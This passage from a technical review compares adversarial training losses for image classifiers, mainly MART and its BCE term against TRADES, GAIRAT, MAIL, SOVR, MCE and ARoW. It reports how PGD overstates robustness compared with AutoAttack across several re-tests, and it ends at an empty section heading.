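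| TRADES | 84.2% | 56.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| MART | 84.2% | 58.6% | 57.4% | 54.6% | 54.5% |

MART leads in every robustness column, including those for the logit-gap attack, so the original claim did not depend only on CE-based attacks. Its lead is largest at the last epoch, because the other methods had lost more robustness to overfitting by then. Part of its lead at the final checkpoint therefore comes from overfitting that the other methods can avoid with early stopping.

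The same results give a small sign that 20 steps were too few. Running PGD for 100 steps instead lowered robust accuracy at the last checkpoint by 2.4 points for MART, 1.9 for TRADES and only 0.3 for standard training. At the best checkpoints, though, the extra steps lowered it by about a point for all three methods, and by no more for MART than for the others.

### Re-tests under stronger attacks

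Later in 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind retrained the three methods on a WideResNet-28-10, using the same weight decay and early stopping for each. Their test combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. This combination gives nearly the same results as AutoAttack. On one published network, the result was 53.38% with the combination and 53.42% with AutoAttack.

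Without extra data, MART reached 51.93% robust accuracy, TRADES 51.91% and standard training 50.80%. The last figure is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, so MART's lead of 1.1 points over standard training is probably real in this setting. Gowal and colleagues picked the better of two MART networks on a validation set, which should add little more than a tenth of a point. MART's natural accuracy was lower, at 80.5% against 84.9% for standard training.

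With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images added, the order changed. TRADES reached 59.45%, standard training 58.41% and MART 58.25%. The last two differ by less than the spread between runs. Their natural accuracies were also within half a point of each other, so with this much data MART behaved much like standard training.

Gowal and colleagues wrote that MART tends to create "moderate forms of gradient masking" against weak attacks. In their most extreme case, a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters) trained with the extra images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks. The drop shows how much PGD-20 can overstate MART's robustness. Even the lower figure was above the best previously published result with extra data, 59.53%, probably because the network was so large.

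Three other groups have published AutoAttack results comparing MART with standard training and TRADES. Kanai and colleagues trained each method three times. Zhang and colleagues trained all three methods themselves for their paper on margin boosting. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used the original authors' shared networks or retrained them with the official code.

| Re-test | Network | Standard | TRADES | MART |
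|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Kanai and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.1% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | WideResNets of several kinds | 52.3% | 52.5% | 50.9% |

MART beats standard training in two rows and loses in two, by 0.7 to 1.5 points each time. The figures for standard training differ by more than two points between groups, so the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between these two methods. The comparison with TRADES is clearer, with MART level in one row and 1 to 2.5 points behind in the other three.

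The standard figure in the last row comes from a network trained with early stopping. Ma and colleagues also tested a standard network trained without it, which scored 44.5%. MART scores 1.4 points lower than the network with early stopping and 6.5 points higher than the one without.

Kanai and colleagues also tested datasets other than CIFAR-10 and found that the result depends on the dataset. The first row and the last two rows of the table are for a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18.

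| Dataset | Standard, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack | Standard, natural | MART, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| SVHN | 45.6% | 46.9% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7% | 23.9% | 53.0% | 49.2% |

MART is less robust on CIFAR-10, more robust on SVHN and about as robust on CIFAR-100, where the difference is within the spread between runs. Its natural accuracy is three to four points lower on all three datasets. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, MART did better than other methods that emphasise important examples. Kanai and colleagues suggest this is because it does more than weight the loss, but they did not test that explanation.

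MART's lower natural accuracy accounts for its deficit on CIFAR-10, because robust accuracy counts natural mistakes as failures. Of the images that the smaller network classifies correctly before an attack, 59.9% survive AutoAttack with MART and 58.8% with standard training. On CIFAR-100 the shares are 48.6% and 44.7%. These higher shares don't make MART the better method, since a network can raise its share by misclassifying images that an attack would have flipped anyway. They do suggest that MART trades some natural accuracy for a higher survival rate among the images it still classifies correctly, and that on CIFAR-10 this trade slightly lowers robust accuracy.

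The re-tests may disagree partly because the groups chose their checkpoints differently. Kanai and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest test-set accuracy under ten-step PGD, while Gowal and colleagues used forty steps and separate validation images. If PGD overestimates MART's robustness by different amounts at different epochs, the epoch with the best PGD score will tend to be one where the overestimate is large. Gowal and colleagues warn about this and say that the evaluation used for early stopping also needs to be strong.

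### The released network

Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 using MART with 500,000 extra images, as in the released network, and reported 65.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack. RST, the earlier method with the TRADES loss, reached 63.10%.

Under AutoAttack the order reverses, and RST is more robust than MART. Croce and Hein measured 59.53% for RST, a drop of 3.6 points. Gowal and colleagues report that their best network trained without extra data reached 57.20% and was more robust than MART trained with extra data. If the released MART network is the one in the 2020 results, it lost at least 7.8 points when the attack changed, more than twice as much as RST, and ended at least 2.3 points behind it.

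Gowal and colleagues' own MART network with extra data scored higher, at 58.25%. The released network's result therefore probably understates what MART can do with extra data, but even 58.25% is no higher than the figure for standard training.

### Why PGD overestimates MART

The gradient that PGD follows gives part of the answer. An attack on CE lowers the true logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong logit with a weight equal to its probability. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class, "cat", a probability of 0.4. If "dog" has 0.5, the attack lowers the cat logit with weight 0.6 and raises the dog logit with weight 0.5. If the nine wrong classes share the other 0.6 equally, the cat logit's weight is unchanged but each wrong logit's is only about 0.067, so the attack moves the image away from "cat" but not towards any particular class. An attack on the difference between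 one chosen wrong logit and the true logit gives both a weight of one.

Results from Ma and colleagues fit this account. MART's accuracy was 55.84% under PGD on CE with 100 steps and five restarts. It fell to 51.00% under PGD with the same step size aimed at each wrong class in turn, and to 50.94% under the full AutoAttack. Aiming at one class at a time therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop between PGD on CE and AutoAttack. Switching to the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 4.8 points for MART, 3.4 for early-stopped standard training and 2.4 for TRADES.

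Switching the attack's loss from CE to the logit gap did not by itself make the attack stronger against MART. MART kept 56.09% accuracy when the attack targeted whichever wrong class currently had the highest logit, slightly more than under PGD on CE. Such an attack may keep changing its target when several wrong classes are nearly tied.

Three explanations of MART's weakness are in circulation, and they overlap.

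Kanai and colleagues blame small logit margins. They plotted the highest wrong logit minus the true logit for CIFAR-10 training images under attack. Standard adversarial training gave two peaks, one at wide margins for easy images and one near zero for hard images. MART and similar methods gave a single sharp peak near zero. Kanai and colleagues interpret this to mean that these methods shrink the margins of easy images without widening those of hard ones.

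A small margin matters only in relation to how fast the logits can change. Let L_k be a number such that changing every colour value by at most ε changes logit k by at most L_k ε. No permitted attack can then flip the prediction if

$$z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x) \;\ge\; \big(\max_k L_k + L_y\big)\,\epsilon$$

If ε = 8/255 and both constants are 20, the right-hand side is about 1.25, so a margin of 2 would guarantee safety but a margin of 1 would not.

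The histograms alone therefore can't show that a network is less robust. Halving every logit would halve the margins without changing any prediction, so a peak near zero might only mean that the network is less confident. Kanai and colleagues estimated the constants from the size of each logit's gradient at the image and counted the images that fail the condition. Most of the methods that emphasise important examples had more such images than standard training. Because the estimate is local, meeting the condition no longer guarantees robustness, but the count doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

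The second explanation is high entropy, which means that a prediction spreads its probability fairly evenly over the classes. According to Kanai and colleagues, Kim and co-authors in 2021 traced the weakness of MART and a related method to high entropy and proposed giving high-entropy examples more weight. When Kanai and colleagues tested this remedy under AutoAttack, it raised robust accuracy by two points on SVHN but stayed within half a point of standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They consider the logit margin more closely related to robustness, which seems right, since a prediction can have high entropy and still be hard to flip.

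Ma and colleagues offer the third explanation, imbalanced gradients. An attack on the logit gap tries to both raise a wrong logit and lower the true one. For some colour values, these aims require opposite changes, and the attack follows the larger gradient. In their one-dimensional example, an attacker may move a point by up to 2 in either direction. The gradient for lowering the true logit is larger, so the attack moves the point to +2, where the classifier is still right, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

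To measure the imbalance, they consider only the colour values where the two aims conflict. They add up the size of the net gradient where the wrong logit dominates, r₁, and where the true logit dominates, r₂:

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

Their attack avoids the problem by working in two stages. For the first 20 steps, it tries only to raise the wrong logit or only to lower the true one, switching between the two from one restart to the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximizes the wrong logit minus the true one.

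Ma and colleagues do not count MART among the six defences they call susceptible, although its imbalance ratio was higher than that of two of them. Their attack lowered MART's robust accuracy to 51.50%, which is 1.4 points below the result of the best other single untargeted attack and short of their two-point threshold. Early-stopped standard training lost slightly more, 1.6 points. They explain the mismatch between MART's ratio and its result by noting that the ratio describes the gradients at the starting image and can fall as the attack proceeds. Xingjun Ma and James Bailey also co-wrote the MART paper, but the results do not favour MART, which ranks below TRADES and early-stopped standard training in all of the stronger tests.

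So imbalanced gradients in this strict sense explain little of MART's drop. In the same paper, label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, raised the measured robustness of a standard adversarially trained network from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD. Under the paper's own attack, robustness fell slightly, from 44.7% to 44.5%. Ma and colleagues suspect that methods which push the nearest decision boundary away have a similar effect, because all the wrong classes end up about equally distant.

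BCE could plausibly do the same. It always pushes hardest on the strongest wrong class, and for ambiguous images the prediction that minimizes it evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. That would raise the entropy of the predictions and make PGD on CE less effective. But each BCE step also widens the logit margin more than a CE step does, which should help. The KL term could equally be responsible, since it makes the network less confident on natural images. All these measurements come from full MART networks, so they can't separate the effect of BCE from that of the KL term.

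### The authors' checks for masking

Wang and colleagues did look for gradient masking, and gave three reasons for ruling it out:

- PGD-20 succeeded more often than a one-step attack, leaving 55.6% accuracy instead of 65.7%.
- Attacks with access to the network succeeded more often than attacks carried over from another network, which left 82.7%.
- SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, did no better than PGD.

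These are sensible checks, and MART's results on them are probably accurate. The checks detect missing or useless gradients, but not an attack that follows accurate gradients towards a poor objective.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated the gap on four other defences, which passed these three checks and two more but were far less robust under AutoAttack than under PGD. The robustness of one, adversarial interpolation, fell from 73.1% under PGD to 36.5% under AutoAttack. SPSA did not reveal the problem because it optimised the same kind of objective as PGD. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with their two-stage objective, its success rate on the adversarial interpolation network rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

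The disagreement with Gowal and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Targeted attacks can use MART's gradients, so the gradients are not masked in the sense the 2020 paper tested. But PGD-20 still overestimates MART's robustness, which is what Gowal and colleagues mean by moderate masking.

PGD and AutoAttack results can also diverge when the loss is plain CE. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) reports that stopping the training attack early on a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy only from 53.6% to 53.2% under ten-step PGD, but from 48.5% to 46.0% under AutoAttack.

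### How much of the lost lead is due to training settings?

Much of MART's lead over standard training disappeared when the models were retrained, even under the same attack. On WideResNet-34-10, the 2020 paper reported MART 5.9 points ahead under PGD-20 at the best epoch. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with both methods on the same architecture, the lead was 1.6 points under PGD-20 and 0.7 under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues found MART level with early-stopped standard training under PGD and 1.4 points behind under AutoAttack. Retraining thus reduced MART's margin over standard training by four points or more, and the stronger attack reduced it by about one more.

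The choice of attack matters more in the comparison with TRADES. The original lead over TRADES was 2.2 points under PGD-20. It was 0.8 points after Zhang and colleagues retrained the models, and it became a deficit of 1.1 points under AutoAttack.

Pang and colleagues show that training settings can have effects of this size. They compared the published settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found them highly inconsistent, even for the same network. In their own runs with standard adversarial training, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Two common sets of defaults, one from TRADES and one from a study of early stopping, gave robust accuracies about five points apart. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Differences between loss functions are small compared with these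 effects.

MART's main CIFAR-10 comparison used a weight decay of 0.0035, seven times the highest value among the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues list (0.0005). The high weight decay may have helped MART and hurt the methods compared with it, but this is only a suspicion without a test of each method at several values. Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for all three methods and found a much smaller lead for MART.

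Early stopping is the other big influence. Pang and colleagues report that, in earlier benchmarks, stopping standard adversarial training at the right epoch helped as much as almost all the improvements proposed by then. Gowal and colleagues only partly agree, because TRADES kept an advantage in their tests when every method stopped early.

None of this is direct evidence against BCE. The experiment that swapped it for CE kept the other settings fixed, so a badly tuned baseline from another method can't explain the gap. But the best settings for CE and BCE may differ, and the experiment used an attack that overestimates MART's robustness. In the re-tests, PGD overestimated robustness by 0.9 to 1.4 points more for MART than for standard training. If BCE caused all of that difference, its gain of roughly 2.3 points would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.4 under AutoAttack. The gain might remain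 intact if the KL term caused the difference instead.

### A similar loss under AutoAttack

The re-tests by Gowal and colleagues, Kanai and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all judge MART as a package. The nearest thing to a swap of CE for BCE under AutoAttack comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a related loss called margin cross-entropy (MCE). For logits z, true class y and a wrong class y′, it is

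$$\mathrm{MCE} = \mathrm{CE}(z, y) + \mathrm{CE}(-z, y')$$

The second part applies softmax to the logits with their signs reversed, so it is small when y′ has a lower logit than the other classes. Like BCE, the full loss adds a penalty on wrong classes to CE and equals twice CE when there are only two classes. In their training code, the penalty covers every wrong class, while BCE's covers only the strongest.

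| WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.3% | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| Standard with MCE | 85.6% | 55.4% | 52.1% |
| MART | 83.1% | 55.8% | 50.9% |
| MART with MCE | 83.7% | 56.3% | 52.8% |

MCE improves the robustness of standard training by 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 under AutoAttack. An extra penalty on wrong classes can therefore add robustness that survives a strong attack, which makes it more plausible that BCE's penalty could too. But MART gained about as much from MCE, 2.0 points, even though its BCE loss already penalises the strongest wrong class, so MCE adds something that MART with BCE lacked.

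The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the outer loss. For standard training, Zhang and colleagues used MCE both to find the adversarial examples and to update the weights, so part of the gain may come from a better attack during training. MART's BCE has no such effect, because MART finds its adversarial examples with plain CE.

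## Do other losses do the same job better?

Several losses that penalise hard examples more than CE does have beaten MART under AutoAttack. The most direct approach, weighting whole examples, has done far worse. Each method that beat MART differs from it in other ways besides replacing BCE, so none of these results directly shows how BCE compares with another loss.

### Weighting whole examples

GAIRAT and MAIL multiply the CE of each adversarial example by a weight. For a batch of training images, the loss is

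$$\sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x_i'), y_i), \qquad \bar{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

GAIRAT comes from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. It counts κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands before the network misclassifies it, out of a maximum of T:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/T)\big)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and T = 10, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.5 for one that withstands five steps, and about 0.00005 for one that withstands all ten.

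The case for explicit weights depends on what the paper calls a blocking effect. In ordinary training, hard examples have large losses, so they already influence the network most. Adversarial training trains the network to keep losses small under attack, which makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to which examples matter. If this is right, it also counts against BCE, because its extra penalty depends on the same predictions.

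MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) replaces the step count with a margin between probabilities on the adversarial example:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)}}, \qquad \mathrm{PM} = p_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')$$

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* uses this margin instead of a step count because the margin varies continuously and doesn't depend on the path the attack took. A step count has only eleven possible values when T = 10.

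Weighting shifts emphasis between examples in a batch, while BCE's margin term only adds to each example's loss. For example, a hard cat photograph might have the adversarial prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), with cat first, and an easy one (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Under CE, the hard photograph's loss is about 9 times the easy one's. BCE raises both losses, and the ratio rises to about 10. With γ = 10 and β = 0.5, MAIL's weights are 0.998 and 0.029, which raise the ratio to about 300. In a batch split equally between these two kinds of photograph, with the weights normalized to average 1, each easy one would count for 6% of what it does under plain CE.

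BCE therefore changes the balance between these two examples very little. It mainly changes the direction of each example's gradient, which no example weight can do.

### How far the weighted methods fall

GAIRAT looks excellent under PGD. In its original paper, a WideResNet-32-10 scored 57.8% under PGD-20, compared with 52.0% for standard adversarial training. Its authors acknowledged that it would not hold up equally well against every attack. Three later comparisons on WideResNet-34-10 and CIFAR-10 show how large the difference is:

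| Comparison | Standard, PGD | GAIRAT, PGD | Standard, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanai and colleagues | 55.1% | 62.9% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54.1% | 59.0% | 50.1% | 44.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.3% | 54.0% | 46.4% |

GAIRAT's robust accuracy is 5 to 10 points higher than that of standard adversarial training under PGD, but 6 to 10 points lower under AutoAttack. MAIL follows the same pattern. Kanai and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same network at 56.0% under PGD and 43.3% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy was 16.7%, seven points below standard adversarial training.

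GAIRAT's failure is more serious than MART's. Yang and colleagues tested GAIRAT against the parts of AutoAttack separately and found 63.1% accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD on CE but 55.2% under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A random search should not beat an attack with useful gradients, so this is a strong sign of gradient masking. For MART, PGD on CE was the stronger attack, as expected, with 56.3% accuracy against 58.6% under Square Attack.

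Measurements by Kanai and colleagues point to the cause. Of the methods they compared, GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest gradients of CE with respect to the image, so PGD has little gradient to follow. Their average logit margins on adversarial training images were also tiny, at 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL on a ResNet-18, compared with 3.66 for standard training and 3.46 for MART. Margins depend on the scale of the logits, but these figures suggest that MART behaves much more like standard training than like the weighted methods Kanai and colleagues group it with.

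### One-vs-the-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues concluded that hard examples need a different loss and not just a larger weight. They chose the one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR):

$$\mathrm{OVR}(z, y) = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

OVR treats each logit as a separate yes-or-no classifier and adds up their losses. For a photograph of a cat, one logit classifies the image as cat or not cat, another as dog or not dog, and so on. The total loss is small only when the true logit is well above zero and every wrong logit is well below zero, whereas CE requires only that the true logit be well above the others.

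OVR is never smaller than CE, and Kanai and colleagues found it about four times as large for random logits and ten classes. It also penalises every wrong class, whereas BCE's margin term penalises only the highest-scoring one.

Their main theorem concerns a simplified problem with one example, whose logits all start at zero and follow the gradient directly. In this setting, the logit margin under OVR eventually becomes twice the margin under CE, regardless of the constant weight on either loss.

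The reason lies in how quickly the gradients shrink as the margin M grows. Under CE, the total probability of the wrong classes falls roughly as e^(−M), and so does the speed at which the margin widens. Under OVR, the true logit rises to about M/2 while the wrong logits fall to about −M/2. Each gradient depends only on its own logit, so it shrinks as e^(−M/2), much more slowly. Solving for the margin after a long training time t gives

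$$M_{\mathrm{CE}} \approx \log(Kt), \qquad M_{\mathrm{OVR}} \approx 2\log t$$

Multiplying CE by a weight w replaces t with wt, which adds only the constant log w to the margin, so reweighting cannot match OVR in this problem.

The same argument applies to BCE. Its gradient on the true logit is between one and two times that of CE, so in this problem it can add at most about log 2 (0.69) to the eventual margin. BCE speeds up the correction of hard examples but does not change the long-run growth of the margin.

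The ratio of the OVR margin to the CE margin approaches two slowly. With ten classes, the exact solutions give margins of 4.4 for OVR and 4.2 for CE at t = 10. At t = 1,000, the margins are 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio was closer to two in real training. Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss, using the same learning rate, and the average margin at the end was 1.87 times as large with OVR as with CE. The ratio was 1.78 with WideResNet-34-10, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100.

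### Why only the hardest examples get it

Kanai and colleagues found that using OVR on every example produced the largest margins but not the most robust network. As they applied it to more of each batch, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened, a sign of overfitting. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when they applied OVR to the hardest 40% of each batch.

Their method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest loss), therefore ranks the adversarial examples in each batch by logit margin. It applies OVR to those with the smallest margins and CE to the rest:

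$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{\text{easy}} \mathrm{CE} + \lambda \sum_{\text{hard}} \mathrm{OVR}\Big]$$

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the hard group is 40% of the batch and λ is 0.4. The best share for the hard group ranged from 20% on SVHN to 50% on CIFAR-100. SOVR mainly changes which logits the hard examples move and how long they keep moving them. It does not simply give those examples a larger loss, since λ is below one.

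| AutoAttack | Standard | MART | TRADES | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 46.9% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | 45.6% | 46.9% | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7% | 23.9% | 23.2% | 24.3% |

SOVR beats standard training by 0.6 to 2.9 points and MART by 0.4 to 2.7. It beats TRADES by about a point on CIFAR-100, trails it by about a point on SVHN, and roughly matches it on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Using SOVR for the natural-image part of TRADES gives the best result in all four settings, but it beats SOVR alone by only 0.2 points on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

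Ranking the losses by PGD accuracy would have reversed their order. On the ResNet-18, SOVR was the most robust of the three but scored 50.9% under 100-step PGD, below standard training at 52.5% and MART at 54.0%.

The WideResNet comparison with standard training is fairly well controlled. Both methods find adversarial examples by attacking CE and use the same learning rate, so the 1.2-point gain comes from the loss in the outer step. This gain is better evidence than the MCE results are that changing only this loss can improve robustness under AutoAttack. The comparison with MART is less well controlled, because Kanai and colleagues tuned SOVR's two settings for each dataset but kept MART's λ at 6.

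SOVR's advantage over MART may not extend to perturbations larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-100 with a bound of 16/255, MART scored 9.4% under AutoAttack, SOVR 8.1% and standard training 7.5%. On CIFAR-10 at the same bound, MART and SOVR differed by no more than the spread between runs.

### Margin-maximising cross-entropy

Averaged over all the wrong classes, MCE, the loss from the margin-boosting paper, is

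$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y} \mathrm{CE}(-z, k)$$

Reversing the signs of the logits, as the second part does, turns each probability p_k into one proportional to 1/p_k. Write r_k for these reversed probabilities, which add up to one. The gradient of the added part is then

$$-r_y \;\text{ on the true logit}, \qquad \frac{1}{K-1} - r_k \;\text{ on each wrong logit}$$

For the prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), this adds −0.06 to the gradient on "cat", 0.29 on "dog" and −0.12 on each of "frog" and "truck". BCE's margin term adds −0.40 on "cat" and 0.50 on "dog". MCE therefore raises the true class only slightly here. It mostly makes the wrong classes more equal, by lowering the strongest and raising the weakest.

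The results show no sign that this levelling inflates the PGD score by making PGD on CE less effective. With standard training, accuracy fell by 3.3 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack for MCE and by 4.0 points for CE.

Adding MCE improved every method Zhang and colleagues tried, but by very different amounts. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 1.9 points for standard training, 1.0 for adversarial weight perturbation (which also perturbs the network's weights during training), 0.5 for TRADES and 0.2 for GAIRAT. GAIRAT gained 2.8 points under PGD-20, so almost all of its apparent improvement disappeared under AutoAttack.

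They also checked whether MCE helps merely by making the loss larger. A ResNet-18 trained on doubled CE scored 50.9% under PGD-20, against 51.0% with ordinary CE and 51.9% with MCE in their main comparison. The table that reports the doubled loss lists MCE at 51.0%, apparently by mistake, since the paper gives that figure for ordinary CE elsewhere.

BCE's gain could come partly from larger gradients. The control, doubling CE, made almost no difference here, which weakens that explanation. The control doesn't rule it out for MART, where doubling the first part of the loss would also change its balance with the KL term.

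### What MCE replaced in MART

MART's two-point gain from MCE looks like a direct test of BCE against another surrogate, and MCE did replace BCE completely. But Zhang and colleagues changed the rest of the loss as well:

$$\mathrm{MCE} + \lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')\,(1 - p_y) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,r')\,(1 - r_y)\Big]$$

Here p and r are the ordinary and reversed probabilities on the natural image, and p′ and r′ are those on the adversarial example. The second KL term is new. This loss also uses λ = 1, whereas Wang and colleagues used 5 or 6.

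The new term's weight works against the idea behind MART. If the network gives "cat", the correct class, a probability of 0.97 and each of three wrong classes 0.01, MART's usual weight is 0.03, but the new weight, 1 − r_y, is 0.997. If the network is badly wrong, giving "cat" 0.01 and the other classes 0.8, 0.095 and 0.095, the usual weight is 0.99 and the new one is 0.18. The modified loss therefore strongly regularises images that the network already classifies well, as TRADES does. That could account for some or all of the two-point gain.

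Two details of the paper add to the uncertainty. The formula for MART with MCE applies the classification loss to the natural image, though this may be a notation error. The pseudocode for standard training divides MCE's added part by an extra factor of K. If the experiments did the same, that part was a tenth as strong on CIFAR-10 as in the formula.

### ARoW

Yang and colleagues removed the classification loss on adversarial examples altogether. The ARoW loss is

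$$\mathrm{CE}_{\alpha}(p(x), y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)$$

CE_α is label-smoothed cross-entropy. With ten classes and the usual α = 0.2, its target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others. The network learns from the adversarial example only through the KL term.

| AutoAttack | Standard | TRADES | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 54.0% | 54.3% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
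| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 28.7% | 29.1% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 51.9% |

ARoW beats MART in every row and is more accurate on natural images. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, its natural accuracy is 87.7%, compared with 83.2% for MART. Their accuracies are nearly equal under the self-adjusting PGD on CE, at 56.4% and 56.3%. When the attack switches to the rescaled logit gap, ARoW falls to 55.2% and MART to 51.9%.

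Part of ARoW's lead depends on stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over successive epochs to limit overfitting. Yang and colleagues used it for all methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It helped every method they tested except MART, for which they had to lower the weight decay. Without averaging, ARoW scored 53.0% on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, TRADES 53.2% and MART 51.0%. ARoW's lead over MART shrank from 3.3 points to 2.0, and its lead over TRADES disappeared.

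The choice of weight seems to explain little of ARoW's lead over MART. Yang and colleagues also trained CoW, a variant that reverses MART's rule by multiplying the KL term by p_y(x). CoW scored 54.8% against the rescaled logit gap, almost as much as ARoW and nearly three points more than MART. Label smoothing also explains little, since removing it lowers ARoW's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points. ARoW and CoW both use a classification loss on natural images, while MART uses BCE on adversarial ones. This difference is a plausible source of the gain, but replacing BCE with CE on MART's adversarial examples might not have helped.

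Yang and colleagues also examined which test images benefit, grouping them by the probability that a standard adversarially trained network gave the true class under attack. Among the hardest images, with probabilities below 0.3, MART classified 150 correctly under AutoAttack and ARoW classified 148. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the numbers were 729 and 865. Most of ARoW's advantage thus comes from moderately hard images, and neither method classifies many of the hardest correctly.

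### One prediction under each loss

The next table shows the losses on two of the earlier predictions for a cat photograph. One is wrong, with "dog" as the only strong rival to "cat". The other is right and gives the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities.

| Loss | (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.22, 0.2, 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BCE | 1.61 | 1.16 |
| CE with MAIL's weight, before rescaling | 0.91 | 0.88 |
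| MCE | 2.48 | 2.17 |
| Label-smoothed CE, α = 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

The rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. For instance, MCE cannot fall below ln 3, or 1.10, with four classes. BCE separates the two predictions most, and its loss is 38% higher for the misclassified one. ARoW would apply label-smoothed CE to the natural image, not to either of these adversarial predictions.

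GAIRAT and OVR are missing because the probabilities do not determine their values. GAIRAT depends on how many attack steps the image withstood, and OVR depends on the raw logits. If the logits are the logarithms of the first set of probabilities, OVR is 1.76, but adding 2 to every logit raises it to 2.47 without changing any probability.

### Which results are comparable?

SOVR, MCE and ARoW each come from a different group, and no group trained all three. Their raw scores are therefore not comparable. Standard training alone ranges from 50.1% to 54.0% across the three papers, a wider spread than most of the gains. A fairer comparison uses each method's lead over the baselines that the same group trained. These are the leads in percentage points under AutoAttack, for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

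| Method | Over standard | Over TRADES | Over MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOVR | +1.2 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Standard training with MCE | +1.9 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| MART with MCE | +2.7 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| ARoW, with weight averaging | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.3 |
| ARoW, without weight averaging | +1.6 | −0.2 | +2.0 |

All five beat MART by more than a point, so it is fairly safe to say that better options than the full MART loss exist for this network and dataset. Their advantage over TRADES is less than one point, and one of them does worse than TRADES. The table is not a sound basis for ranking the five against each other, because even within a paper the groups tuned their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

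These comparisons also don't show that BCE is the weak part of MART, because the methods differ in their KL terms. SOVR and standard training with MCE have no KL term, ARoW weights its KL term differently, and MART with MCE has an additional one. A direct test would keep MART's attack, weighted KL term and training settings, and replace only BCE with OVR or MCE. None of the three groups reports that experiment.

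## Who uses it now, and how can one tell whether to use it?

BCE is now used mainly as part of MART. Researchers who build a new method on MART tend to keep its loss, which includes BCE. Few seem to have chosen BCE on its own merits, and the most robust published networks use TRADES. Current practice therefore gives little guidance on whether BCE would help in a particular project. Training four versions of the loss and comparing the results would give a better answer.

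### Methods that took it over from MART

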